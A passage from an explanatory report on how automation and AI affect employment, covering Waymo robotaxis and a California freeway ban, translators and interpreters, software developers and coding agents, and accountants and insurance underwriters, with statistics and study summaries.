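Driverless taxis are further along. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day (state data in Hubbard (2026), *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Nearly half of the miles its cars drive carry no passenger, which raises the cost of each ride and limits how far fares can fall. An independent study found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles (TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026)).

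Waymo's cars ran into trouble on freeways despite their low average crash rate. On 5 November 2026 three of them drove into a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard", a decision that became public six days later. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in all five areas that had them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, which California's order did not cover. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company had already paused freeway rides in May because its cars had trouble detecting construction zones.

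The department wants proof that the cars can recognise construction zones and emergency vehicles before it lifts the order, and it has set no date. In this case, a rule is restricting the technology because it repeatedly failed in a particular way. Waymo's rides on city streets continue, as do its freeway tests with a person behind the wheel. The order does not cover Aurora's trucks in Texas, but long-haul trucks do most of their driving on freeways, where road works are common.

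There is little evidence on how robotaxis have affected drivers' jobs and pay. If a full-time driver completes about 80 rides a week, Waymo's Californian rides in September equalled the work of about 4,500 drivers. The number of jobs lost is probably smaller, because some passengers would otherwise have driven themselves, taken a bus or stayed at home. Most ride-hailing drivers in the United States are self-employed, so they could lose work or earn less per hour without changing the count of taxi drivers in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' employer survey, which excludes the self-employed.

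## Translators and interpreters

Translators work with written text, and interpreters with speech or sign language. They are counted as one occupation in American statistics, and Frey and Osborne estimated its probability of computerisation at 0.38. Free machine translation has been online since 1997. Yet according to a Bureau of Labor Statistics review, employment in the occupation grew by 49.4 percent from 2008 to 2018, while total US employment grew by 6.6 percent.

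The number of translators and interpreters has since stopped growing. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes a count of employees and a wider count that includes the self-employed. The wider figures for 2016 and 2023 come from the trade publication Slator, and the 2024 figure comes from the Bureau's *Interpreters and Translators*. The median pay for 2025 comes from Wagedex, which tabulates the Bureau's data.

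| Year | Employees | Employees and self-employed | Median pay of employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 13,600 | – | – |
| 2002 | 18,600 | – | $32,590 |
| 2008 | – | 50,900 | – |
| 2011 | 47,950 | – | $44,160 |
| 2016 | – | 68,200 | $46,120 |
| 2018 | – | 76,100 | – |
| 2021 | 52,170 | – | $49,110 |
| 2023 | 51,560 | 78,300 | $57,090 |
| 2024 | – | 75,300 | $59,440 |
| 2025 | – | – | $60,170 |

The Bureau changed its methods after 2018, so small differences across that year mean little.

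### Why the number grew

The Bureau attributes the growth mainly to globalisation, because companies that sell abroad need contracts, manuals and websites in other languages. Migration added demand at home, much of it for services required by law. Michigan Public's *If AI is so good, why are there still so many jobs* (2024) cites the Civil Rights Act of 1964, under which bodies such as courts and schools must provide language services. Hospitals that take federal money have the same duty. Schools, hospitals and government together provided 29 percent of the occupation's jobs in 2024.

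Cheaper translation may also have helped. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, quoted by Chemjobber (2023), describes services in which a person corrects a computer's first draft. These services cost about 40 percent less than ordinary translation, and customers responded by translating more documents. If the draft halves the translator's time per word and the price falls by 40 percent, the price elasticity of demand must be about 1.4 to keep translators' total hours level.

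It is doubtful that demand for translation was elastic. Frey puts the American translation industry's revenue at $33.5 billion in 2012 and $37 billion in 2021, an increase of 10 percent, while consumer prices rose by about 18 percent. If demand had been elastic, customers would have spent more in real terms as translation got cheaper, particularly since trade and migration were also increasing demand. But $37 billion is nearly half a million dollars per American translator, so the figure probably covers much more than their work.

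### Rules, phrases and the first Google Translate

Early machine translation systems relied on handwritten dictionaries and grammar rules. A 1954 experiment on an IBM 701 computer raised hopes of translating Russian scientific papers automatically, but the ALPAC report to the US government in 1966 cast doubt on whether machine translation was feasible, and funding shrank. In 1997 Babel Fish made machine translation available to anyone with a web browser. It did not visibly hurt the occupation, and the number of translators and interpreters working as employees nearly tripled between 1999 and 2009.

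Google Translate, launched in 2006, used statistics from large collections of texts in two languages to estimate which phrases usually correspond to each other. The translations were often clumsy but good enough for a reader to tell what a page was about. Google released a mobile app in 2010.

Growth in employee jobs slowed at about that time, from about 11 percent a year between 2002 and 2011 to less than 1 percent a year over the next decade. The wider count, which includes the self-employed, kept rising until at least 2018, so much of the later growth probably came from them. The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* finds that translators' pay relative to the American average peaked around 2010.

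The timing alone is weak evidence that Google Translate caused the slowdown. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan had created work for interpreters in the 2000s, and American forces left Iraq in 2011. The occupation had also tripled in ten years from a base of 13,600, so its growth was likely to slow at some point.

### The Frey and Llanos-Paredes study

To get around the problem of timing, *Lost in translation* (Frey and Llanos-Paredes, 2025) compares 695 local labour markets in the United States. It finds that the number of translators and interpreters grew more slowly where people were more interested in Google Translate. Coconote's *AI Impact on Translation Jobs* (2025), a set of lecture notes on the study, gives the effect as 0.7 percentage points less employment growth for each 1 percent rise in use. Frey estimates that about 28,000 more translator jobs would have appeared between 2010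 and 2023 without machine translation.

A simple comparison could mislead, because areas that use Google Translate heavily differ in other ways. A city with many recent immigrants will probably have both more searches for it and more work for interpreters. In a place short of translators, people may turn to the app because they cannot find one. Llanos-Paredes and Frey therefore added an instrumental variable, something that shifts the use of Google Translate but should affect translators' jobs in no other way. They also ran placebo tests, which repeat the analysis where machine translation should have had no effect. Both checks supported the result.

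The direction of the effect is more certain than the figure of 28,000. The comparison shows how areas that used machine translation heavily fared relative to those that used it lightly, and turning that into a national total assumes that machine translation had no effect common to all areas. If it helped American firms sell abroad and so created translation work everywhere, the comparison would miss that work, and 28,000 would be too high. The estimate could also be too low, because translators work remotely. When a company in Chicago replaces a freelancer in New Mexico with software, the job disappears from an area that may use Google Translate very little.

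The data are also thin. The 695 areas have an average of about 115 translators and interpreters each, out of some 80,000 in total, and the American Community Survey, one of the study's sources, reaches roughly one person in a hundred each year. The translation vendor wxrks objects that the study covers only the United States, so some of the missing jobs may have gone to cheaper translators abroad. American translators would still have lost those jobs, but machines would not have caused all of the loss.

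Job advertisements give the study some independent support. Demand for Spanish, Chinese, German, French and Japanese skills grew more slowly in areas with heavy use of machine translation, including in jobs outside translation. The war years cannot easily explain this slower growth.

### Neural translation from 2016

In 2016 Google began to replace its statistical translation system with a neural network, which uses the whole sentence as context and produces much more fluent translations. Understanding AI's *How human translators are coping with competition from powerful AI* notes that Google first used the transformer, the type of network behind ChatGPT, for machine translation in 2017. Translators thus faced an early relative of today's chatbots five years before most other office workers did. But *Not lost in translation*, an OECD paper on job vacancies from 2015 to 2019, still describes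 machine translations as often inaccurate.

*AI-Driven Labor Substitution* examines how Google's new translation system affected translators on a large online marketplace for freelance work. The system did not cover every language, so the researchers could compare covered languages with others before and after its introduction. The number of paid human translations fell, both in the market as a whole and for individual translators. Work fell more for analytical texts than for those with cultural or emotional content. The national number of translators and interpreters was still growing strongly at the time, which is possible because online freelancers are a small part of the occupation and do no courtroom interpreting.

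Agencies stopped paying many translators to translate from scratch and instead paid them to correct machine drafts, which the trade calls post-editing. One Czech subtitler told the Financial Times that a large agency cut its rate from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it switched to post-editing. The subtitler would have to work more than three times as fast to earn the same per hour. A translator of legal and financial texts reported that per-word rates had been cut by about half. Mark Rawson, who translates between English and Chinese, called careful post-editing "two or three times harder than pure translation work", because the editor has to study the source and the draft together.

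If Rawson is right, machine translation has lowered rates by more than it has reduced the labour. Agencies can still impose the lower rates if enough people accept them. Experienced translators told the newspaper that they refuse post-editing and that less skilled people take it instead. *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation (2025)* also mentions reports of translators leaving the industry and of a shortage of subtitlers. Autor and Thompson predict that when tools lower the expertise a job needs, pay falls and employment rises. Translators' pay has fallen, but the number of American translators has not risen in recent years.

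### Language models from late 2022

Older translation systems needed many texts that people had already translated between the two languages. A large language model can often manage with a few such texts if it has seen plenty of writing in each language. Users can also ask it for a certain tone or give it a glossary. In 2024 OpenAI demonstrated a version of ChatGPT that interpreted a spoken conversation between Italian and English. Luis von Ahn, who runs the language-learning company Duolingo, said that Google Translate could have done something similar about eight years earlier. By then Duolingo used software for much of its course material, but it kept people for the text on its buttons, where mistakes were unacceptable.

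Freelance translators lost work soon after ChatGPT's release. Qiao and colleagues (2023), in *AI and Jobs: Has the Inflection Point Arrived?*, studied 2,276 freelancers on an online platform, matching translators with similar workers in construction design, a field that ChatGPT should barely have affected. After the release, translators took fewer jobs, and their earnings from translation fell by 29.7 percent relative to the designers'. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note that prices on such platforms hardly changed, so the loss came from having less work. The earnings estimate excludes work that translators found elsewhere and covers only the first months after the release. Over the two years after ChatGPT appeared, the number of new translation projects on the main online marketplaces fell by almost 50 percent, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's index of online work.

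Translation prices fell in China. 虎嗅网's *AI翻译冲击下，翻译行业从业者面临生存困境与转型抉择* (2026), based on interviews with four translators, reports that rates for written work dropped from 350–500 yuan per thousand characters to 150–200. The earlier figure was for high-end work in 2017, so the comparison probably exaggerates the fall. Beginners have suffered most, because machines now do the simple, low-paid jobs that used to give them experience, and clients want translators who have worked on projects for years.

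About 6.87 million people work in translation in China, and the number is still growing by 0.9 percent a year, according to a talk by Peng Tianyang, a dean at a Beijing university, reported in *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？* (樊, 2026). Machines complete nearly 30 percent of Chinese firms' translation tasks without human involvement, and people edit machine output for another 40 percent. The industry's output fell in 2025, so more people are sharing less revenue, although the official figures leave out technology companies that sell AI translation.

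American translators with staff jobs have done better than freelancers, but their pay has also fallen after inflation. Their median pay rose 16.1 percent from 2019 to 2025, against 24.5 percent for the median occupation, according to Wagedex. Consumer prices rose by about a quarter over the same period, so translators' real pay fell about 7 percent. In a 2024 survey that Frey cites, more than three-quarters of translators expected generative AI to reduce their income.

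### Interpreting

Interpreters are better protected from automation than translators. A translator can finish a document sooner by correcting a machine draft, but an interpreter has to stay for the whole conversation. As with pilots, software saves no labour until it can do the whole job. Mistakes in a courtroom or hospital can do serious harm, and most states require court interpreters to be certified. The Bureau also expects more work for sign-language interpreters as deaf people make more calls through video relay services.

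Demand in China follows the same pattern: 73 percent of clients want interpreters in person and 60 percent want written translation. But live AI subtitles have taken over small events there, and translators who spoke to 虎嗅网 estimate the loss at a fifth or more of all interpreting orders. One agency owner now charges 8,000 yuan a day for high-end medical interpreting, up from 3,500 in 2017.

Interpreters who keep their jobs can still face worse working conditions. Thompson (2026), in *Interpreters Are Suffering Worse Working Conditions as Employers Integrate AI*, spoke to employees of LanguageLine, a large American interpreting company. AI has not replaced them, but they describe heavier workloads, erratic schedules and burnout.

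The official count combines the two jobs, so growth in interpreting can hide a decline in translation. If half of the 76,100 jobs in 2018 were in interpreting, and these grew by 2 percent a year, the 2024 total of 75,300 would mean that translation had lost about 15 percent of its jobs.

### Growing more slowly than without the machine

The number of translators and interpreters in the United States fell by about 4 percent between 2023 and 2024. All of the decline was among the self-employed, who went from about 25,000 people (32 percent of the occupation) to 20,000 (27 percent), while the number of employees rose from about 53,000 to 55,000. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects growth of only 2 percent over the next decade. Its forecast of 22 percent growth for 2008–2018 was less than half the actual growth, but its forecast of 80,300 jobs for 2026, reported by Slator in 2018, is well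 above the latest count.

Machine translation may have displaced many translation jobs even during the 49 percent growth before 2018. The wider count rose by about 27,000 between 2008 and 2023. If Frey's estimate is right, it would have risen by about 55,000 without machine translation, to roughly 106,000. In that case, there were about a quarter fewer jobs in 2023 than there would otherwise have been.

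This kind of loss falls mostly on people who never became translators. Nobody can identify them, and they may have found equally good work elsewhere. Established translators get fewer new clients and have less power to negotiate rates, which is less painful than dismissal but can last for decades.

Weaker demand can also turn slower growth into decline, even if machine translation doesn't improve. On the figures above, the occupation grew 2.9 percent a year and would have grown 5 percent without machine translation. If trade and migration had supported growth of only 1 percent, the same reduction would have shrunk the occupation by about 1 percent a year. The fall since 2023 could therefore come from better software, weaker demand or both. The losses among freelancers point to software, because Qiao and colleagues found that translators lost work relative to other freelancers on the same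 platform in the same months.

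## Software developers and AI that writes code

In 2013 Frey and Osborne rated software development among the jobs safer from automation. AI has since become better at writing code than at most other office work. *AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026), a Federal Reserve study, reports that computer and mathematical occupations employ 3.4 percent of American workers but accounted for more than a third of queries to Claude in early 2025. Almost all of those queries were about programming.

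The first AI coding tools, usually called assistants, suggested the next few lines while a developer typed. A coding agent takes a written request, such as a bug report, then finds and changes the relevant files, runs the tests and submits the result for review. By late 2026, agents were often finishing tasks that would take a skilled developer a day or more. GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code, reported in October that agents were involved in one in three pull requests (proposed changes that someone reviews before they join the product). A year earlier, the share was less than one in ten, according to Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026).

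### Developers and programmers

American statistics separate software developers, who design programs and usually write code too, from computer programmers, who mainly write and test code. The table's figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' employer survey. The 2024 figure for developers is from *Software Developers salary*, which tabulates the same survey.

| | May 2024 | May 2025 | Change |
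|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | 1,654,440 | 1,687,890 | +2.0 percent |
| Computer programmers | 109,870 | 92,230 | −16.1 percent |
| Both | 1,764,310 | 1,780,120 | +0.9 percent |

The number of programmers was falling long before AI could write code, so the first two rows don't by themselves show that AI is replacing the people who only write code and sparing the people who design it. Fortune (2025) puts the number of programmers at just over 300,000 in 1980 and above 700,000 in the dot-com boom. In the household survey that FRED publishes, the number of full-time programmers fell from 689,000 in 2000 to 422,000 in 2022 and 352,000 in 2025, so about four-fifths of the loss came before ChatGPT could have affected it.

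Some of the decline in programmers is probably a change of job title. The household survey finds almost four times as many programmers as the employer survey, presumably because many people whom employers call developers describe themselves as programmers. Crane and Soto used developers' own descriptions of their work and concluded that most write code themselves, although O\*NET's task list suggests that they mainly plan. The combined row for developers and programmers is therefore the safest to use, and it shows growth of less than 1 percent in a year.

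Coder employment has grown more slowly since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Before then, jobs that involve a lot of programming were growing at just under 5 percent a year, according to The Decoder's summary of Crane and Soto's data. To find out how much of the slowdown came from trouble in the industries that employ coders, Crane and Soto calculated how many coders there would be if coders had remained the same share of each industry as it grew or shrank, and compared that with the actual number. After this adjustment, coder employment was still growing about 3 percent a year more slowly than before ChatGPT, but it had not started to fall.

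The Bureau of Labor Statistics has also lowered its growth forecast for software developers. It previously projected 16 percent growth between 2024 and 2034, according to O\*NET's *National Employment Trends*. In *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, updated in August 2026, it projects 10 percent between 2025 and 2035, against 3 percent for all occupations. It expects demand to come from software for AI, robotics and connected devices, and from spending on security. It projects a 7.3 percent fall in programmer employment, according to WageDex's *Software Developer Job Outlook*.

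### Openings and hires

Job postings respond faster than employment. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, found that American postings for software developers rose almost 15 percent between late February 2025, when Anthropic launched the agent Claude Code, and the summer of 2026. All postings fell 7 percent over the same period. Software postings were still 27.5 percent below their February 2020 level, while postings overall were close to theirs. In Britain, developer postings also rose, by 14 percent from January 2025, while total vacancies fell by about 10 percent, Fortune (2026) reports. In Germany and France, software's share of all postings did not recover.

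Actual hiring has been weaker. American companies hired about 113,000 software engineers in the year to April 2026, compared with 239,000 in the peak year of 2022, and the number has fallen every year since the peak. These figures come from *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026), a newsletter report that draws on two commercial databases. Openings at tech companies worldwide rose 44 percent from January 2024, while American hires fell 17 percent. Rachitsky thinks this is because good engineers have become harder to hire. Another possibility is that fewer engineers are leaving their jobs, which would reduce hires without reducing headcount. Some postings are also for jobs that nobody intends to fill. The recruiting-software company Greenhouse put these at 18 to 22 percent of postings on its platform, according to *Good Night, and Good Luck* (Pallás, 2026), a software engineer's review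 of the jobs data.

The rebound may also be fading. Rachitsky found that engineering openings grew 15 percent through 2025 but only 2.5 percent in the year to November 2026, when there were fewer openings than in March.

### What 718 firms got from coding agents

Postings and headcounts cannot show AI's effect, because so much else changed at the same time. The best evidence on that effect comes from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), by the Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton. They used data from Jellyfish, whose software lets managers track the work of engineering teams. From January 2021 to March 2026, the data cover 718 firms, about 700,000 workers and some 300 million events, including code submissions, progress on assigned tasks and calendar meetings.

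Because the firms adopted AI tools at different times, Chen and Stratton could compare the change at each firm after adoption with the change over the same months at firms that had not yet adopted. In an earlier analysis of Jellyfish data, they dated adoption from the day a firm started using a business licence for GitHub Copilot or Cursor, two widely used coding tools. The comparison is fair only if early and late adopters would have changed in similar ways without the tools. Chen and Stratton argue that the timing of adoption depended largely on how long security checks, legal approval and pilot projects took, and that these delays had little to do with how fast a firm was growing.

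| Outcome | After adopting assistants | After adopting agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12 percent, not significant | +30 percent |
| Commits (saved changes to code) | +9 percent | +20 percent |
| Pull requests | +5 percent, not significant | +23 percent |
| Finished tasks and projects | small rise, not significant | small rise, not significant |

Finished work means items closed in Jira, a program teams use to list their tasks. An item closes once the code is in use, and a larger kind of item, the epic, closes when a whole project or feature is complete. For AI agents, the data rule out an increase in finished work of more than 12 percent. Firms might have closed the same number of items while making each one bigger, so Chen and Stratton trained a model to predict how long an engineer would need for each item. The average predicted time did not change.

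Most of the extra code therefore did not become extra software, which Chen and Stratton attribute to a bottleneck in code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision.

A second reason would hold even if review had stayed as quick as before. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) estimates that writing and testing code takes only 25 to 35 percent of the work of producing software. Meetings, debugging, documentation, review and working out what the customer needs take the rest. If only the coding gets faster, output per hour rises by this much:

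| Coding's share of the work | Coding 30 percent faster | Coding twice as fast | Coding takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | 6 percent | 14 percent | 33 percent |
| 30 percent | 7 percent | 18 percent | 43 percent |
| 35 percent | 9 percent | 21 percent | 54 percent |

Every figure in the first column is below 12 percent. Chen and Stratton's results are therefore compatible both with no gain in output and with the entire gain one would expect from 30 percent faster coding. They do rule out the possibility that firms turned 30 percent more code into close to 30 percent more software.

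The same caution applies to their employment results. They found no detectable change after firms adopted agents, whether they counted everyone who listed the firm as their employer on LinkedIn or only the engineers active on Jellyfish. The first estimate rules out a decline of more than 2.9 percent in a firm's total staff, and the second a decline of more than 13.8 percent in its engineers. If engineers are a fifth of the staff, a 13.8 percent cut in engineers lowers the total by 2.8 percent, so the two limits are nearly equivalent. On the figures in the table, agents would save about 7 percent of engineering labour, and a firm could have cut that share of its engineers without it showing up in either estimate.

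Mass replacement of engineers would have been easy to see, and it did not happen in these firms up to March 2026. But the comparison would miss an effect that reached every firm at once, or one that came through new companies that never needed many engineers.

Other researchers have found similar losses between code and product. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) summarises work by Demirer and colleagues, who found that AI tools increased new projects and releases by less than they increased commits. They also found more new applications in software marketplaces but no matching rise in total use. This matters because cheaper software creates jobs for developers only if demand is elastic enough. If coding were 30 percent of developers' work, AI reduced the time it took to zero, and developers' pay were half the cost of software, demand would need an elasticity of about 2.2 to keep their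 employment from falling. People have limited time to use apps, however many are available. Companies that want software for their own operations may be further from saturation, but app marketplace data don't measure their demand.

### Deciding what to build and answering for it

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think the limits on automating software work will last. Their essay *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (2026) describes the work as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". AI has shrunk the middle layer, writing the code. The outer layers are deciding and specifying what to build, and checking the result and being accountable for it. Wladawsky-Berger (2026), summarising the essay, adds a third requirement: engineers need a deep understanding of the code and the business to do both. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that better AI alone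 will not automate the outer layers. Software has few legal barriers to automation, so they expect most other professions to be even better protected.

They also examined the best-known stories of AI layoffs in software and found other causes. The payments company Block attributed 4,000 job cuts in February 2026 to AI, but it had more than tripled its headcount during the pandemic and was under financial pressure. Snap blamed AI for about 1,000 cuts in April, but an activist investor had earlier demanded savings, and 150 of the jobs were in its augmented-reality division. When Intuit cut 3,000 jobs in May, the press blamed AI, but the chief executive denied it.

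New York State asks companies that file notice of a mass layoff to tick a box if AI was a reason. None of the more than 160 companies that filed in the first year ticked it. By late May 2026, only the coffee company Nespresso had, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. Companies that praise AI to investors evidently describe their layoffs differently to a regulator, and a false statement to the regulator is riskier.

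This is good evidence against AI-driven mass layoffs but weaker evidence against AI-driven job losses. Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI affects employment mainly through slower hiring, and the New York form does not cover people whom a company never hired. They also cite a survey of more than 1,000 executives in which 21 percent had made large job cuts in anticipation of AI and only 2 percent because of AI they had put to use. They take the gap as a sign that executives have fallen for a misleading story. But the workers who were cut still lost their jobs because of AI, or at least because of the expectation of it.

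The explanation for why the outer layers are hard to automate combines two claims that need separate tests. One is that AI is bad at deciding and checking, and agents do still have trouble with these tasks. *The Customer Is the Builder* describes a physicist who supervised an agent writing scientific software and spotted an invalid physical calculation that had passed all the numerical tests. It also cites a benchmark on which agents struggle to configure and connect the many parts of a large company's systems.

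Coding agents are improving, though, and already do part of the checking. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) tracked changes that five coding agents made to popular open-source projects. The agents' changes contained warning signs of security problems no more often than people's did, and they needed no more follow-up work per line. But the odds that a project later undid a change ranged from half the baseline for the best agent to 31 percent above it for the worst. People may have given the agents easier, better-specified tasks, which would make the agents look better than they are. Changes from some agents already received more reviews from bots than from people.

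Jellyfish, which sells tools for measuring this kind of output, claims that turning on AI code review doubled the number of pull requests its own engineers got through. In Chen and Stratton's data, however, pull requests rose without an increase in finished work. Still, if review is the bottleneck, faster review should help where faster coding did not. Eastwood's article from MIT's business school, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, reports that researchers expect better AI to ease the human bottlenecks.

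The other claim, that someone must be accountable, does not depend on how good AI is. A company can sue a supplier or dismiss an engineer, but it can't do either to a program. However, accountability, like the signature rule in radiology, requires a person's involvement but not necessarily many hours of their work. An engineer who trusts an agent and its automated reviewers could answer for ten times as much code. The job then depends on how much checking people think is necessary, which is likely to shrink as agents make fewer mistakes.

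Deciding what to build looks more durable, because it depends on knowing what customers and colleagues want, much of which nobody has written down. Hiring data fit this. Rachitsky reports that openings for product managers, who decide what a software team should make, have risen 56 percent since the start of 2023, against 43 percent for engineers, and that product managers' share of hires into the main product jobs rose from 16 percent in 2021 to 21 percent. But product managers are not developers, so people could keep making these decisions while the work moves out of the developer's occupation, particularly if product managers can have agents build what they specify. Crane and Soto expect that people in other occupations may start programming with AI, which would make software grow faster than the number of people whose job is to write it.

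Narayanan and Kapoor explain well why there have been no mass layoffs so far, but their forecast that capability improvements alone will not change this is less certain. The forecast is strongest for deciding and weakest for review, the step that Chen and Stratton found was limiting output. How far agents can take over the outer layers also affects how much they can speed up AI research, much of which is software work.

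### Other explanations for the slump and the rebound

The fall in software hiring began before ChatGPT. Using Indeed's data, Pallás found that American software postings peaked on 28 February 2022 at 2.3 times their pre-pandemic level. They had fallen 39 percent by the time ChatGPT came out nine months later, which was 53 percent of the total decline. Companies had hired too many people in 2021 and then cut back.

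The start of the slump closely matches the rise in interest rates. The Federal Reserve began raising them on 16 March 2022, two weeks after postings peaked, and took them from 0.08 to 5.33 percent in about a year and a half. Software costs money to build before it earns any, so higher rates hurt software companies more than most businesses. Rates explain the rebound less well. The Federal Reserve started cutting them in September 2024, but software postings did not begin to rebound until the following spring, and postings overall did not rebound.

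A tax change may also have affected hiring. From 2022, American companies had to spread the research-expense deduction for developers' pay over five years instead of taking it at once. Congress reversed this in July 2025, shortly after postings began to recover. Pallás found no serious study of its effect on hiring. If the effect was large, it would distort Crane and Soto's estimate, because their method treats anything that hits coders harder than other staff in the same industry as a shock to the occupation. The rule raised the cost of employing developers but not, say, salespeople.

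AI also seems to have saved too little labour to explain all of the slowdown Crane and Soto found. Growth was 3 percent a year lower for a little over three years, which left about a tenth fewer coders than there would otherwise have been. Assistants, the only AI tools most firms had for the first two of those years, raised lines of code by 12 percent in Chen and Stratton's data. If coding is 30 percent of the work, that saves about 3 percent of labour. Agents would bring the saving to about 7 percent, but only recently and only in firms that had adopted them. The rest of the slowdown must have other causes, such as the aftermath of the 2021 boom, the tax rule, or firms hiring less because they expected AI to do more than it yet did.

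Spending on AI itself is the main alternative to cheaper code as an explanation for the rebound. Companies worldwide invested $581.7 billion in AI in 2025, 130 percent more than the year before, according to Stanford's *AI Index*, as quoted by Pallás. Much of that goes on chips and data centres, but companies also need people to build the products. Indeed found that jobs with AI in the title made up 37 percent of the increase in software postings between May 2025 and May 2026. The true share is probably higher, since some engineers who work on AI don't have it in their job title. By April 2026, more than 47 percent of software postings mentioned AI, according to Fortune (2026), although many of those employers may only want someone who can use AI tools. Jobs that come from this spending depend on investors continuing to fund it, rather than on people continuing to want more software as it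 gets cheaper.

Indeed notes that the rebound coincided with the arrival of agents and was more consistent in English-speaking countries, which it suggests adopted agents earlier. But many of the companies that build AI are in the same countries, so the pattern fits the spending explanation equally well.

If cheaper code were creating the jobs, firms that adopted agents should have hired more people than firms that had not, but Chen and Stratton found no such increase. In a separate note, the Federal Reserve (2026) found no fall in job postings among the firms and industries that used more AI, which counts against large losses but does not show that AI added jobs. Crane and Soto expect demand for code to be more elastic in the long run because firms may need time to think of new products, but so far the Jevons paradox in software is mostly a prediction.

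### Fewer young developers

Most of the new demand is for experienced people. Senior roles made up 71 percent of the increase in software postings in the year to May 2026, according to Indeed. Stanford's *AI Index* found that employment among American developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20 percent since 2024 while the number of older developers grew.

A small increase in the total can hide such a fall. Suppose that developers aged 22 to 25 were a tenth of the occupation in 2024. Losing a fifth of them removes 2 percent of all developers, and the number of older ones has to rise by only 2.2 percent to make up for it. Part of that rise happens without hiring, as developers age. Someone who got a first job at 23 in the boom of 2021 turned 26 in 2024 and moved into the older group. Even if firms recruit almost nobody, the number of older developers will keep rising for some years as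 the many people hired during the boom turn 26, and will then stall.

Firms cut back on beginners in any slump, which could explain the decline in junior hiring without AI, but this explanation fits 2022 and 2023 best. Since the spring of 2025 employers have been posting more software jobs, and few of the additional ones have been for juniors. One would expect this if AI agents do the small, well-specified tasks that firms used to give to beginners. Chen and Stratton's result does not contradict this. If juniors are a tenth of engineers, a firm that stopped employing them altogether would have 10 percent fewer engineers, which is still a decline of less than 13.8 percent.

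*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau paper, finds that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent for new graduates from the college majors most exposed to AI. Earnings fell partly because graduates took jobs in lower-paying sectors. The count of developers does not include graduates who find other work.

Developers' pay does not yet fit Autor and Thompson's prediction that people left with only the hard tasks will earn more. Their median pay rose 2.2 percent, from $133,080 in May 2024 to $135,980 in May 2025, slightly less than inflation. A shift in employment from junior to senior developers raises the median even if nobody gets a raise, so pay for developers with the same experience probably fell a little after inflation.

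The official count of developers is still growing, but that is weak evidence that someone can enter the occupation today. The juniors whom firms aren't hiring now would have become experienced developers in the 2030s. Firms may need fewer experienced developers by then if coding agents keep improving, but if the agents stall, firms will be short of them, as hospitals are now short of radiologists.

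## Accountants, clerks and telephone operators: why some jobs grew and others shrank

Accountants and bookkeepers work on the same accounts, and the same software took over part of both jobs. The number of accountants then grew for decades while the number of bookkeepers fell. Bookkeepers and accounting clerks record transactions, check them against bank statements and add up the totals. Accountants decide how to treat the figures and explain them to clients and managers.

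The spreadsheet program VisiCalc went on sale in 1979. It could do in seconds calculations that used to take a person a whole day, according to a WFAE radio programme (2015). The BBC's *How computing's first 'killer app' changed everything* cites the podcast Planet Money, which found that the United States had 400,000 fewer accounting clerks than in 1980 and 600,000 more accountants. Arithmetic had been most of the job for many clerks. Allen Sneider, an accountant and VisiCalc's first registered owner, told the podcast that people could now play "the what-if game", such as asking what would happen if they hired more staff. When each answer cost a day's pay, few clients wanted one for every idea. Once answers cost almost nothing, clients asked for many, and someone still had to choose the assumptions and interpret the results.

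Planet Money's count does not show how much of the change came from spreadsheets. Total US employment grew by about half over the same period, so the number of accountants would probably have risen even without spreadsheets.

The number of accountants has since fallen. UCLA Anderson Review's *Technology’s Hidden Role in the Accountant Shortage* reports that the country has 1.6 million, 340,000 fewer than five years earlier. Employers complain that they cannot find enough accountants, and fewer people are taking the professional exam than at any time since 2006. Friedman, Sutherland and Vetter found that accounting majors fell from 22 percent of business graduates in 1990 to 14 percent in 2021, while finance majors rose from 10 to 16 percent. UCLA Anderson Review suggests that time-saving software may have helped to cause the shortage. Because employers still want more accountants than they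 can find, the fall in numbers does not show that machines have replaced them.

### Insurance underwriters

Insurance underwriters decide whether to cover an applicant and at what price. Frey and Osborne gave them one of their highest scores for risk of automation, 0.99. According to *Oops*, an article from ITIF, a think tank that favours automation, the number of underwriters rose 16.4 percent from 2013 to the end of 2021, while the number of recreational therapists, whom Frey and Osborne had rated the safest, fell 8.9 percent. Total US employment grew by roughly 9 percent in those years, so underwriters also gained as a share of all jobs.

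Eight years is too short to refute a forecast for the next decade or two. The count stops a year before ChatGPT's release, so it cannot show what has happened to underwriters since language models became able to read an application and draft an assessment. It also does not show how much of the work software had already taken over while insurance sales grew.

Even a perfect exposure score would leave open whether an occupation grows or shrinks. Germany's Institute for Employment Research rates tax clerks as 100 percent automatable because software exists for nearly all of their core tasks. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), which used these ratings in a survey of employers, cautions against reading them as forecasts of job loss.

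### Removing the easy tasks or the hard ones

An exposure score also doesn't show whether the automated tasks were the easy or the hard part of the job. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, argue that this determines how pay and employment change. They assume that workers in an occupation must be able to do every task that has not been automated, so the hardest remaining task limits who can enter. Automating the easy tasks raises pay and lets fewer people in, while automating the hard ones lowers pay and opens the job to more people.

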